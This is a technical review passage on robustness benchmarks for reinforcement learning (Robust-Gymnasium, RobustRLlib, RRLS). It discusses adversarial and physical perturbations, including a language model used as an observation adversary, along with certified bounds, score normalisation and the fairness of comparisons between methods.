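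Robust-Gymnasium includes a more unusual adversary, a large language model. Gu and colleagues give it the current state of the Ant robot, the current and previous rewards, and a permitted range of noise. They prompt it to disturb the observation if the reward has risen, and to return a slightly changed state. PPO lost more return under this attack than under uniform noise between 0.2 and 0.8, and attacks every 100 steps did more damage than attacks every 500 steps.

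The comparison between the uniform noise and the language model isn't entirely fair. Both adversaries were supposed to stay within the same range, but the published code doesn't check the model's reply before passing it to the agent, so a reading changed by 2 would get through. The noise can also only raise readings, while the code lets the model raise some and lower others.

Uniform noise is also a very weak baseline, as PPO's Hopper results show. The language model doesn't see the policy network and gets only two rewards as feedback, so it has much less information than PA-AD. It may be a useful adversary where gradients are unavailable. To show that, researchers would need to clip its changes to a fixed budget and compare it with a learned adversary under the same budget and attack frequency.

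### Are worst-case adversaries too harsh?

One objection to learned adversaries is that nothing in ordinary use behaves like them. In Andam and colleagues' study, each SA-RL or PA-AD adversary trained for two million steps against its victim. Errors from a worn sensor aren't chosen to exploit the robot's weaknesses, and a human attacker would need control of the sensors and either a copy of the policy or a lot of time with it. Li and colleagues themselves describe strong attacks as relatively rare in the real world.

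Another objection is that an attack can make the task impossible. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must cross a narrow bridge. The robot could recover from briefly losing nearly all its sensor information in an open field, but no amount of training will get it across the bridge if it loses the same information there. An attack of fixed strength can therefore be too weak in one place and too strong in another.

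Their solution is to vary the strength so that a policy adapted to the attack could still earn a reasonable return. For every state s and action a, the attack must satisfy

Q(attack) ≥ Q(worst) + α [Q(nominal) − Q(worst)]

Each Q is the best return still achievable after taking action a in state s. The three Q values assume the chosen attack, the worst allowed attack, and no attack. If the best achievable return is 1,000 without an attack and 200 under the worst one, then with α = 0.6 the chosen attack must leave a return of at least 680 achievable.

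Nobody knows these best returns for a complex robot, so the method estimates them with a neural network based on a slowly updated copy of the agent. It tries 40 attack strengths, finds the largest that meets the condition, and draws the actual strength at random from a distribution based on that limit.

Schott and colleagues tested this for training HalfCheetah agents. Agents trained at one fixed attack strength did well mainly at that strength. Drawing the strength uniformly at random made agents more broadly robust, and the new method with α = 0.6 did better still at every strength tested, while keeping a higher return without an attack. This is good evidence that adjusting the attack helps training, but it comes from one robot and mostly from one gradient attack, so it doesn't show how the agent would fare against PA-AD or SA-RL.

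The same idea would be awkward in a benchmark because the strength of the attack would depend on estimates made for each agent, so two agents could face quite different tests. A simpler way to keep a test solvable is to choose a small budget. Li and colleagues argue that small changes to an observation almost never change which action is best. They prove that when this holds, the best policy without attacks is also the best policy under attack. If so, a steep fall in return would point to a flaw in the agent that better training could remove. Their proof covers only tasks with a finite set of actions, so it does not strictly apply to the Hopper. The trade-off also remains in practice, since Advis had the best worst case on the Hopper in Andam and colleagues' tests but the lowest return without an attack.

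The objection about realism is really about the budget and the attacker's access. If a budget of 0.075 is unrealistic, the sensible response is to lower it. Keeping the budget and weakening the adversary makes the result depend on how badly the adversary searches. Random noise is a reasonable test of whether an agent tolerates sensor noise. To support a claim that an agent withstands every perturbation within a budget, the test should include several kinds of learned adversary, each tuned against that agent.

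Even that isn't proof, because no search is guaranteed to find the strongest possible adversary. As with a grid of environments, the lowest mean return in a test is, apart from sampling error, only an upper bound on the worst case. If 2,328 adversaries can't push an agent's mean return below 1,500, the true worst case may still be 200.

### What certified bounds add

A certificate proves an upper limit on the damage that any attack within the budget can do. One method passes ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a unit calculates 2x₁ − x₂, where x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. Its output must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. Repeating this for every layer gives a range that contains every action an attacker could cause. The range is often too wide, because the method treats related values as if they could vary independently.

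In video games, an agent picks from a short list of actions, so researchers can count how often the range leaves the chosen action unchanged. Li and colleagues report this as the action certification rate. If the rate is exactly 100% over an episode and the policy isn't random, no attack within the budget could have altered that episode.

An agent with a low certification rate can still score well under attack. In the game BankHeist, one of Li and colleagues' agents scored 1,307 without an attack and about 1,243 under two gradient attacks, yet its certification rate was zero. A high rate doesn't guarantee a good score, since an agent can reliably choose mediocre actions. The rate also applies only to the budget it was computed for. An SA-DQN agent for the game Pong had a rate of 100% at a budget of 1/255 and won every point, but it lost almost every point under PGD at 5/255.

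Robots need a different kind of certificate, because almost any change in a reading changes the torque slightly. What matters is how much return an attack can remove. Andam and colleagues give a limit of this kind in their companion study:

loss of return ≤ 2R/(1 − γ)² × D

R is the largest reward or penalty possible in one step, and D measures how much an attack changes the policy's action probabilities on average, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the formula limits the return an attack can remove to 20,000 × R × D. But the discounted return always lies between −100R and 100R, so no attack could remove more than 200R anyway. The formula is therefore informative only when D is below 0.01. It is used to guide training, where a loose limit can still help, and the practical version drops some terms and estimates R from experience.

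Randomised smoothing may give more useful limits. It adds a known amount of random noise to every observation, so a small attack can only slightly change the distribution of what the policy sees. This makes it possible to calculate a return that the agent will exceed with high probability under any attack within the budget. Li and colleagues cite two 2022 papers that applied the technique to reinforcement learning. The drawback is that the agent always has to act on noisier observations. RoAd-RL's Gaussian noise defence also adds noise to observations, but the benchmark doesn't calculate the guarantee.

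## How well do existing methods hold up in broad tests?

The performance of existing methods fell markedly in two broad tests, often under changes that a real robot could easily encounter. Gu and colleagues tested ten methods when they released Robust-Gymnasium in 2025, and Chen and colleagues compared 20 for RobustRLlib in October 2026. In the RobustRLlib tests, robust methods did better than standard ones on average, but their advantage shrank as the disturbances grew.

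### PPO and SAC under noise

Gu and colleagues began with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They trained PPO and SAC without noise, then added Gaussian noise to either the observations or the actions. They published the results as curves. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, list PPO's returns as numbers. Without noise, PPO earned 5,751. With noise, it earned:

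| Where the noise acted | Standard deviation 0.10 | Standard deviation 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Observations, in the test only | 901 | 616 |
| Actions, in the test only | 3,790 | 3,072 |
| Rewards, in training only | 6,812 | 6,351 |

The smaller amount of observation noise, 0.10, cut PPO's return by 84%, while the same amount of action noise cut it by 34%. Ordinary training left this agent fragile. Motor commands run from −1 to 1, so 0.10 is 5% of their range, but it can be a large share of a joint's normal swing. These results therefore don't show that sensor faults are worse than motor faults in general.

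SAC's performance also fell under noise. It fell most when the noise was present only during testing, so agents that trained with noise seem to have learned to compensate for some of it.

Reward noise in training seems to have helped PPO, whose return in the clean test rose by 18% at the lower noise level and 10% at the higher one. Gu and colleagues suggest that training with disturbances may improve performance under ideal conditions. But they used only three seeds for each single-agent experiment, and differences of this size can easily come from chance variation between seeds.

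### Robust methods on shifting tasks

Occupancy-matching policy optimisation (OMPO) is a method for learning while the physics changes. Gu and colleagues trained it on the Ant under varying gravity and wind, and on a Hopper whose torso length varied from 0.3 to 0.5 and foot length from 0.29 to 0.49. OMPO did much worse than on the same robots with fixed physics.

Part of that drop may come from the stronger gravity rather than from OMPO. Gravity averaged 1.5 times normal, and even a perfectly adapted Ant might run more slowly under that load. The experiment also included no standard method for comparison, so it can't show whether OMPO did better than plain PPO or SAC would have.

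Three other robust methods controlled a robot arm in two tasks with misleading correlations. In one, the arm opens a door whose distance varies with the height of its handle. In the other, it lifts an object whose colour varies with its position. An agent can learn to rely on such a correlation and fail when it no longer holds.

Robust state-confounded SAC (RSC) is designed to prevent this. It estimates which parts of the state affect the reward, then generates extra training examples in which the other parts vary. Gu and colleagues compared it with ATLA and with deep bisimulation for control (DBC), which learns to ignore details irrelevant to the task. RSC's rewards stayed the most stable, though generating the extra examples made its training less efficient.

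This test favored RSC, which was designed for this kind of false link, while ATLA was designed for falsified sensor readings. The result is good evidence that RSC handles such links, but it doesn't show that RSC is more robust overall.

### Safe and multi-agent learners

Safe reinforcement learning gives the agent a reward and also a cost, for example for moving too fast, and trains it to keep the total cost under a limit. Gu and colleagues tested two such methods, CRPO and PCRPO, on a walking robot. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 or 0.3 to the actions or the cost signal, during both training and testing.

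CRPO's performance fell quickly, but PCRPO did better with the disturbance than without it, possibly because noise made the agent try a wider variety of movements during training. However, noise of 0.3 on the observations lowered the rewards of both methods. Because the experiment used three seeds, the PCRPO result needs a larger test before it could justify adding noise to every training run.

Members of the benchmark's own team also helped develop the methods that won these comparisons. Shangding Gu is the first author of the PCRPO paper, and Laixi Shi and Yuejie Chi helped invent RSC. Researchers usually know best how to tune their own methods, though this overlap doesn't invalidate the results.

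The multi-agent tests split HalfCheetah's six joints between two agents, trained with either IPPO, in which each agent learns independently, or MAPPO, in which agents share information during training. Noise on both agents' observations, actions or rewards lowered the performance of both methods. With MAPPO, disturbing only one agent lowered performance less than disturbing both. That could be because fewer joints were affected, so it isn't evidence that the undisturbed agent compensated for its partner.

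Together, these experiments used seven of the more than sixty tasks in the suite, from four of its eleven collections, and included no mazes, dexterous hands or humanoids. None of them tested a standard method and a robust one under the same disturbance. They therefore support the claim that current methods are fragile but give little guidance on which method to use.

### RobustRLlib's main comparison

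In their main test, Chen and colleagues compared six standard algorithms with 14 robust ones under the same conditions. Eight of the 20 learn online, by acting in the simulator. The other 12 learn offline, using only about a million recorded steps per task.

The team ran five frozen policies per algorithm, each for 20 episodes per condition. The whole study has 273 perturbation configurations: 220 that change one factor at a time, 44 that compare sources of disturbance, and nine for the compound study. For the Hopper, scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert, and one point equals about 33 units of return.

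Chen and colleagues grouped the 220 single-factor configurations into four levels of severity. On the Hopper, gravity, body and motor strength each differ from their nominal values by 10% at the mildest level and 40% at the most severe. Scores fell for both robust and standard methods as severity rose, and the robust methods led by 10.3 points at the mildest level and 5.1 at the most severe. On the Hopper's scale, those leads would be about 335 and 166 units of return.

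This is the best evidence so far that robust training helps, but it mostly covers changes in physics. Of the 220 configurations, 212 change a physical parameter such as gravity, mass, friction, wind or motor strength. The other eight alter the agent's actions adversarially. No configuration adds sensor noise.

Oddly, the robust methods also had their largest lead where the disturbance was mildest. If they were mainly better at tolerating change, we would expect their lead to grow with severity. Perhaps some of them were better at the tasks even without any disturbance, or perhaps the severe conditions pushed every method's score towards the bottom of the scale, which would shrink the differences between them.

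Differences in the make-up of the two groups may also affect the results. Six of the 14 robust algorithms learn online, compared with two of the six standard ones, and online and offline algorithms faced partly different tasks. When Chen and colleagues instead compared robust methods with the base learners they build on, most families showed smaller gains.

The best type of method varied by task. Methods that reuse old experience, such as SAC, generally scored higher on hopping, running and walking, while methods that learn only from recent experience, such as PPO, did better in an online maze task and in car racing. A benchmark with only walking robots would therefore have favoured methods like SAC.

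### How far to trust domain randomisation

When the physics changed, the best online methods were those that train in altered simulators, such as DR-SAC (SAC with domain randomisation). The best offline methods were those that learn a generative model of the physics and train on the trajectories it generates.

*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found that randomisation did not consistently favour any type of algorithm. Randomisation helped SAC considerably on two walker tasks, but on a finger-spinning task a narrow range worked well for all three algorithms tested. So DR-SAC's success doesn't mean that randomisation suits SAC better than other learners, or that wider ranges are better.

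Training on narrow ranges often beats training on nominal physics alone, but widening the ranges could reduce the gain. Broader ranges did not reliably do better, even when the test conditions were shifted to overlap only with the broader ranges. Chen and colleagues trained DR-SAC on the walking and running robots with a range of 10% either side of nominal. Their result supports modest randomisation, and a 40% training range may not be the best choice for an engineer who expects a 40% change in mass.

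### Declared targets and actual strengths

Most robust methods come with a declared target, the kind of disturbance their inventors set out to resist. Chen and colleagues checked whether the target predicts where a method does best. They used 22 sets of perturbations on the Hopper, once for online methods and once for offline ones, which gives the 44 configurations. Among online methods, the leaders were:

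| Source of disturbance | Leader | Leader's declared target |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | DR-SAC | dynamics |
| Delayed execution | DR-SAC | dynamics |
| Observations | ATLA-SA-PPO | observations |
| Actions | ATLA-SA-PPO | observations |

ATLA-SA-PPO adds the SA-Reg penalty and a memory of the last 100 steps to ATLA, and the memory can help it detect a persistent error. The best-performing offline methods varied from source to source.

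Chen and colleagues correctly conclude that a method's declared target doesn't fully predict its strengths, but this finding is easy to overstate. Both online leaders won on their own targets. They also won on actions and delays, but no method in the comparison declares either as its target, so the winner there had to be a method without that target.

Two methods with the same target can perform quite differently. RARL also targets dynamics, for instance, but it led on none of these four sources. Someone worried about changes in friction can't just choose any method described as robust to dynamics.

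This ranking comes almost entirely from tests on one robot, except for a test of misleading patterns, which used a door-opening task. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a different robot, or a different choice of noise and delays, could change which methods rank highest.

Other research supports the view that robustness to one source of uncertainty doesn't carry over to another. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers 13 types of uncertainty in teams of agents and finds no correlation between robustness to observation, action and environment uncertainty. ATLA-SA-PPO did lead on both observations and actions, but one method on one robot is little evidence of how common that is.

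Wibowo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark for agents that rely on camera images. On tasks with a robotic hand, large changes in colour reduced the success rate of the method PIE-G by about 30% and that of another method, SGQN, by about 64%. Large changes in camera position reversed the order, with PIE-G losing about 81% and SGQN about 43%. These percentages are approximate because the researchers read the undisturbed scores off published graphs, but any error from this is too small to explain the reversal.

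### Several disturbances at once

For the compound study, Chen and colleagues adapted two sets of disturbances from earlier work on moving policies from simulators to physical robots. On the Hopper, they varied friction, mass and motor strength, pushed the torso with a force of 119 newtons, added noise to the torques, and delayed each command by one or two steps. On the Pusher arm task, they varied the physics and the length of the control step, added sensor noise, and moved the target.

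The strongest online method, ATLA-SA-PPO, and the strongest offline method, RORL, which smooths its policy and value estimates around recorded states, were tested with all perturbations active at once. Both fell below half of their nominal scores on both tasks, a larger drop than any single perturbation caused.

On the Hopper, a combined score below half is little evidence of how disturbances interact. Delay alone reduced the score by about two-thirds, and the changes in physics reduced it by even more, so any one of these would have brought it below half. A more informative test would compare the combined loss with the loss predicted from the separate ones. For example, if delay leaves a third of the score and weaker motors leave half, independent effects would leave about a sixth. A result well below that would show that the disturbances make each other worse.

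The choice of methods may also have made the Hopper result look worse. The compound study didn't include DR-SAC, which led the tests by source on dynamics and delays, the disturbances that did the most damage on Hopper. The study shows that two generally strong methods cope badly with several disturbances at once, but not that every existing method would.

The delay did striking damage even though it lasted only 8 to 16 milliseconds, because a balancing robot that reacts late falls over. On Pusher, where the arm can't fall, the physics disturbance was the most harmful, followed by the moved target, which lowered the score by about a quarter. The Hopper policies met the delay only in the test, so these results don't show how well the same methods would do if trained with it. They do give engineers a good reason to measure the delay on their robot before they train a walking policy.

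Some of the Pusher conditions may have been close to impossible. Joint damping, which resists movement, ranged from 0.02 to 1,800 times nominal. The suite sampled it on a logarithmic scale, so about a quarter of the draws would exceed 100 times nominal. An arm with such heavily damped joints and weak motors may be unable to push the object to its target under any policy. In that case, a low score would reflect the difficulty of the task as much as the quality of the method.

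### A humanoid and a drawer

Chen and colleagues also tested five methods in Isaac Lab on more realistic robots, the G1 humanoid and a Franka arm that pulls open a drawer. The methods were plain PPO, DR-PPO, ATLA-PPO, and two robust safe methods, RAMU-PPO and SPiDR-PPO, all with PPO as the base learner. SPiDR-PPO trains under domain randomisation and adds a safety penalty where its predictions of the next state disagree. These tests used three training seeds and 128 episodes per condition.

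For the drawer task, the team chose 14 conditions outside a reference set of training ranges, such as a slippery handle, a 40% heavier cabinet, or a delay of three or four steps when training allowed at most two. An attempt succeeded if the arm pulled the drawer open more than 30 centimetres. Separately, the team added up how much the arm strained its joint limits during each episode and checked whether the total stayed within a fixed threshold.

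DR-PPO and SPiDR-PPO both succeeded about 99.6% of the time, but SPiDR-PPO stayed within the cost budget in 84% of episodes, while DR-PPO never did. A leaderboard that ranked methods by success alone would not have shown this difference.

DR-PPO optimises only the reward, so nothing in its training discouraged it from straining its joints. It might well exceed the budget on an undisturbed drawer too, so its 0% doesn't show that the disturbances made it unsafe. SPiDR-PPO's 84% means that it still exceeded the budget in about one episode in six. Whether that is safe enough depends on what the budget represents on the physical arm, which a simulation can't determine.

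On the humanoid, delay was again a serious problem. One set of tests measured returns under conditions such as very low floor friction and limbs 1.5 times as heavy. A separate test checked whether the robot stayed up for 20 seconds when its commands arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late. The two policies with the highest returns survived only about a quarter of the delayed episodes, while SPiDR-PPO survived the most.

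Chen and colleagues conclude that high performance alone doesn't show that a policy is ready for a physical robot, and these results support that conclusion well. Their evidence that SPiDR-PPO is the best choice is weaker because it comes from two tasks and three seeds, the methods didn't all train under the same range of conditions, and Laixi Shi co-authored both SPiDR and the benchmark.

### Conflicting results and missing replications

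No independent team appears to have rerun either study. This isn't surprising for RobustRLlib, which had been out for less than six weeks by early December 2026, but Robust-Gymnasium's experiments are more than a year old. Wibowo and colleagues, an independent group, reused the benchmark's published PPO results and trained new agents only in a simple grid world of their own.

*OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which simulated robot hands play the piano, is the closest thing to a follow-up. Shangding Gu is also an author of this paper, and its disturbances follow Robust-Gymnasium's framework. Of the six disturbances tested on PPO, noise in the actions and errors in the hands' starting position hurt performance most, while changes in gravity and friction generally did less harm.

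This result is nearly the opposite of what the RobustRLlib compound tests found, where changes to the physics did the most damage. Both results could easily be right. The piano policy tells each joint what position to reach, so a lower-level controller probably offsets much of the extra weight, and a hand above a keyboard doesn't need to keep its balance. But a small error in a finger's position means a wrong note. The two teams also chose their own severities, so neither result shows that one source of disturbance is more harmful in general.

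Xu and colleagues also compared five algorithms on a two-handed version of *Clair de Lune*, with noise in the actions or the rewards. Plain SAC and A2P-SAC, a version of SAC with adversarial training against altered actions, did best. PPO did less well, as did SCPO, a method designed to be robust to changes in physics. EPPO, a PPO variant for changing conditions, did worst.

On this task, two methods claimed to be robust did worse than an ordinary learner, which is a good reason to include a well-tuned SAC agent in any comparison. The result doesn't contradict the average lead of robust methods in RobustRLlib, because methods can lead on average and still lose on many tasks, and that study didn't include these two.

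The piano experiments gave similar results for combined disturbances. On *Für Elise* with three hands, Xu and colleagues started with observation noise, then added disturbances to the rewards, actions, gravity and starting position one at a time. PPO's performance fell as they added more. They tested only one order, so the size of each drop depends partly on which disturbances were already active.

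## Why are robustness scores hard to compare across tasks?

Each task has its own reward scale. An expert policy earns about 3,200 points per episode on Hopper and about 12,100 on HalfCheetah, while a robot arm whose only reward is a penalty for its distance from a target can't earn more than 0. To get one score for a whole suite, researchers have to rescale these returns before averaging them, and their choice of scale can change which method ranks first. Even on a good scale, two scores may not be comparable if one test was harsher or one method had more training.

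### What counts as 0 and what counts as 100

Zouitine and colleagues rescale each return v in RRLS with the formula

score = (v − v_TD3) / |v_M2TD3 − v_TD3|

so plain TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. One unit is the gap between those two methods, which varies from task to task. In RobustRLlib, Chen and colleagues use fixed reference returns for each task:

score = 100 × (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

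R_min is usually the return of a random policy, but R_max has several meanings:

| Task | Score of 0 | Score of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | random policy (−20) | expert (3,234) |
| HalfCheetah | random policy (−280) | expert (12,135) |
| Lunar lander | random policy (−214) | IQL on the nominal task (137) |
| Car racing | random policy (−30) | the return at which the game counts as solved (900) |
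| Reaching arm | random policy (−8.42) | highest possible reward (0) |
| U-shaped maze | random policy (0.23 goals) | most goals the robot could physically reach (5.5) |

A score of 80 on the lunar lander means a policy did somewhat worse than implicit Q-learning (IQL), a standard algorithm for learning from recorded data, while 80 in the maze means it fell somewhat short of a physical limit. On the reaching arm, even a perfect policy would score below 100 whenever the arm starts away from its target.

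A hypothetical example shows how much the upper reference matters. Suppose two agents earn the returns below on two tasks. The lower reference is 0 on both tasks, and the upper reference is 3,234 on the first and either 12,135 or 6,000 on the second.

| Agent | Return, task 1 | Return, task 2 | Average score, ceiling 12,135 | Average score, ceiling 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 4,000 | 62.9 | 79.7 |
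| B | 2,600 | 5,200 | 61.6 | 83.5 |

Agent A earns 400 more reward than Agent B on the first task, which is worth 12.4 points. Agent B earns 1,200 more on the second, which is worth 9.9 points if that task's ceiling is 12,135 and 20 points if it is 6,000. Agent A therefore leads overall if the ceiling is above about 9,700, and Agent B leads if it is lower. Either 12,135 or 6,000 is a reasonable ceiling for a task like HalfCheetah. An expert earns about 12,135, but PPO earned 5,751 in the Robust-Gymnasium tests, so a suite that used PPO as its reference learner would have a ceiling close to 6,000.

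The RRLS results contain a reversal of the same kind. Zouitine and colleagues published their unscaled returns, so anyone can recalculate the worst-case averages over five robots with domain randomisation, instead of M2TD3, as the method that scores 1:

| Method | M2TD3 scores 1 | Domain randomisation scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 8.91 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| RARL | 0.33 | 3.79 |
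| TD3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When scores are divided by domain randomisation's improvement over TD3, RARL moves from behind domain randomisation to far ahead of it. That improvement was only 143 points on Ant and 310 on HumanoidStandup, so RARL scores 7.6 and 10.5 on those two robots, which outweigh its poor scores on the other three. The original scale, which divides by M2TD3's improvement instead, is less extreme only because M2TD3 happened to beat TD3 by a reasonable margin on every robot.

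When agents are tested on a set of video games, a few games can dominate the average score. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced a suite of Atari games, describes a learning method that looked far better than its rivals on average, entirely because of one game, Zaxxon. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar problem in Procgen, a set of 16 games. Earlier papers had scaled each score relative to PPO's, which made the average depend heavily on a few games. Agarwal and colleagues recommend scaling between the estimated minimum and maximum scores instead.

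*Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) proposes choosing the weights through a two-player game. One player picks an algorithm to maximize the average score, and the other picks the task and the reference algorithm to minimize it. The second player's final mixture of tasks and references becomes the weighting, so no algorithm can win just because the weights suit it. However, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found that with 100 seeds, confidence intervals were about 22% wider under such weights than under equal ones.

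Scores from different papers can be incomparable even when the formula looks identical. Chen and colleagues scale scores between a random policy and a fixed expert. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) also scales between a random policy and an "expert", but its expert is whatever policy recorded the training data. If a mediocre Hopper policy recorded the data, a policy that matches it gets the full expert score on this scale but a much lower score on Chen and colleagues' scale.

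Differences between versions of a task can also make scores hard to compare. Omi and colleagues note that authors sometimes copy results between versions that aren't directly comparable. Chen and colleagues take their Hopper reference scores from version 2 of D4RL, a collection of recorded robot data, and apply them to a newer version of the task. Any mismatch affects every method equally, so it can't change the ranking on Hopper, but it does change how much Hopper counts in the average.

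References can also change over time. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar two-reference scale for a language model, whose developers replaced the upper reference with stronger models as their work progressed. The report warns that aggregate scores are directly comparable only within one set of references. The RRLS formula is fixed, but its references are trained agents, so a team that retrains TD3 and M2TD3 gets a slightly different scale.

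### Severity has no common unit

In RRLS, the Ant's torso has a nominal mass of 0.33 and is tested from 0.1 to 3.0, or about 0.3 to 9 times nominal. RobustRLlib's main tests of the Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d stay between 0.6 and 1.4 times nominal. A method could do well in RobustRLlib and collapse in RRLS without the results contradicting each other. The suites also vary different properties. On the Hopper, RRLS varies floor friction and the masses of the torso and thigh, while RobustRLlib's main tests vary gravity, body shape and motor strength.

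Chen and colleagues order their four severity levels separately for each factor on each task, by distance from nominal, and don't match them for difficulty. Here are some examples, as multiples of the nominal value:

| Task and factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, motor strength | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.7 and 1.3 | 0.6 and 1.4 |
| Reaching arm, motor strength | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 |
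| U-shaped maze, motor strength | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Open maze, motor strength | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Door, latch friction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The mildest test of the reaching arm cuts its motors to 40% of normal strength, a larger cut than the Hopper ever faces. The arm's most severe level doubles its motor strength. Doubling a motor's strength is a larger numerical change than cutting it to a tenth, but the cut may well do more harm. In the U-shaped maze, levels 1 and 4 weaken the motors while levels 2 and 3 strengthen them, so a policy that copes well with strong motors could score better at level 3 than at level 1.

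Some perturbations have no natural order. In the mazes, one factor is an adversarial change to the robot's commands, and its levels are different attacks, such as opposing the command or rotating it by 70 degrees. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no single measure of how far these attacks are from nominal.

The average scores at each level show that performance falls as perturbations grow, but they can't show that one factor is more harmful than another. If a policy loses 10 points at level 3 of gravity and 30 at level 3 of latch friction, the friction setting may just be more severe.

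Tying the levels to measurements can give them a shared meaning. Chen and colleagues did this for part of their test of a robot policy that follows language instructions. They measured a delay of 83 milliseconds and a command noise of 0.020 radians on the physical robot and set level 2 to those values, so levels 3 and 4 have more delay and noise than the robot did.

Where no machine exists, a team could set levels by how much they reduce the return of a fixed reference policy. Level 1 could be the value of each factor at which the policy loses 10% of its nominal return, level 2 the value at which it loses 25%, and so on. Equal levels would then be equally hard for that policy, though not necessarily for others. A reference policy that is unusually sensitive to gravity would produce very mild gravity tests. The team would still need to publish the physical values.

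### How much of the gain comes from the base learner

Robust methods build on different base learners, and some base learners are much better than others. Chen and colleagues therefore report two gains for each family of methods. The pooled gain is the family's mean score minus the mean of all six standard algorithms. The paired gain compares each method with its own base learner under the same conditions and averages the differences. The brackets contain 95% intervals:

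| Family | Pooled gain | Paired gain | Methods in the paired figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changes how the policy learns | 9.5 (7.2 to 11.8) | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 3 |
| Online, trains in altered simulators | 9.6 (7.3 to 11.8) | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 2 |
| Offline, changes how the policy learns | 2.9 (1.3 to 4.4) | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 1 |
| Offline, alters the training data | 7.6 (4.2 to 11.1) | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 1 |
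| Offline, uses a generative model | 9.8 (7.9 to 11.7) | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 3 |

The generative methods have the largest pooled gain of any family, at 9.8 points over the average standard algorithm. All three use IQL as their base learner, and plain IQL already leads the average standard algorithm by 7.3 points, about three-quarters of that gain. The generative methods beat IQL itself by only 2.5 points, with an interval that includes zero.

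The pooled gain also depends on which standard algorithms are in the pool. If a seventh algorithm scored 30 points below the current average, adding it would raise every family's pooled gain by about 4 points.

Paired gains are a better measure of what a robust method adds, but they cover only ten of the 14 methods. Three offline methods, RFQI, RORL and RAMBO, have no matching base learner in the comparison, which leaves a single method in each of two families. The interval of −2.7 to 2.1 in the fourth row describes one method, an offline version of RSC. We can infer little from it about other methods that alter the training data, because Chen and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling training seeds, not methods. Adding one more method could easily change the order of the families.

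A paired gain is also unreliable if the base learner was poorly tuned. Omi and colleagues trained 162,864 policies with ten offline algorithms, which learn from recorded data, and tuned each algorithm extensively. On 49 datasets, they compared their results with runs of the original code at its recommended or closest available settings. Tuning raised the scores substantially and moved IQL ahead of BCQ. Plain imitation of the recorded actions, which often comes near the bottom of published rankings, also became considerably more competitive. If a team tunes IQL poorly and then tunes a method built on it more carefully, the method will appear to add robustness even if it adds none.

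Zouitine and colleagues avoided part of this problem in RRLS by building every method on TD3 with the same network architecture, but their results may not carry over to versions of those methods built on PPO or SAC.

### Unequal training

Two methods with the same base learner may still have been trained for different numbers of steps. In RobustRLlib's main comparison, SAC and the online methods built on it trained for 1 million steps, PPO and RARL for 2 million, and the two versions of ATLA for about 5 million.

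Chen and colleagues gave PPO more steps than SAC because PPO learns less from each one. They point out that this didn't give PPO more computing time. On Walker2d, 2 million steps of PPO took 0.8 hours on average, and 1 million steps of SAC took 1.6 hours. For ATLA, they kept the official configuration. They argue that they reproduced an established pairing of training lengths, because the paper that introduced ATLA also trained it for about 5 million steps and plain PPO for 2 million.

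This is a good reason if the aim is to reproduce the earlier result. But the comparison doesn't show how much of ATLA's lead over PPO comes from the adversary, because the ATLA agent also had two and a half times as much training. Chen and colleagues justify PPO's second million steps by showing that it was still making meaningful progress, which suggests that the amount of training matters. As a control, training PPO for 5 million steps on Walker2d would take about two hours per seed at the reported speed.

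For the humanoid and drawer tasks, they instead matched the number of training interactions across methods within each task. ATLA's total apparently includes the phases in which only the adversary learns. If so, ATLA's agent trained on about half as many interactions as PPO's, which put ATLA at a disadvantage on these tasks, although it had an advantage elsewhere in the study.

The offline methods were also trained differently. Nine of the 12 made 1 million training updates, but RORL made 3 million and RAMBO 2 million on some of the robots. RFQI made 500,000 larger updates and kept its best checkpoint, whereas the others kept their last. Chen and colleagues say that the common rules would have broken RFQI's mechanism, but choosing the best checkpoint can by itself raise a score. Agarwal and colleagues found that the Atari method CURL had looked better than an older one, DER, because CURL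 had been scored by a rule based on maximum scores. When they applied the same rule to DER, it scored far higher than CURL.

Methods also differ in whether they train in altered environments. On Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, DR-SAC's training range of 0.9 to 1.1 times nominal already covers the mildest test level for gravity, body shape and motor strength. Chen and colleagues explain that every method used its native training procedure, and that domain randomisation by definition varies the physics, but they don't explain why they chose 10% either side of nominal.

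Forbidding this access would make little sense, since an engineer who can vary the simulator has good reason to. But levels 2 to 4 on these robots are better evidence of how DR-SAC performs under unfamiliar physics. In the U-shaped maze and on the reaching arm, even the mildest tests were outside its training ranges.

In RRLS, the methods differ more in what they can access during training. Domain randomisation and M2TD3 trained on the same ranges of mass and friction used in the test, while TD3 trained only on nominal physics. Zouitine and colleagues say they left out robust methods that can use only the nominal environment because such methods can't learn from the rest of the uncertainty set and so perform worse. That may be true, but an engineer with a single fixed simulator has no other option and can't use RRLS to choose among those methods.

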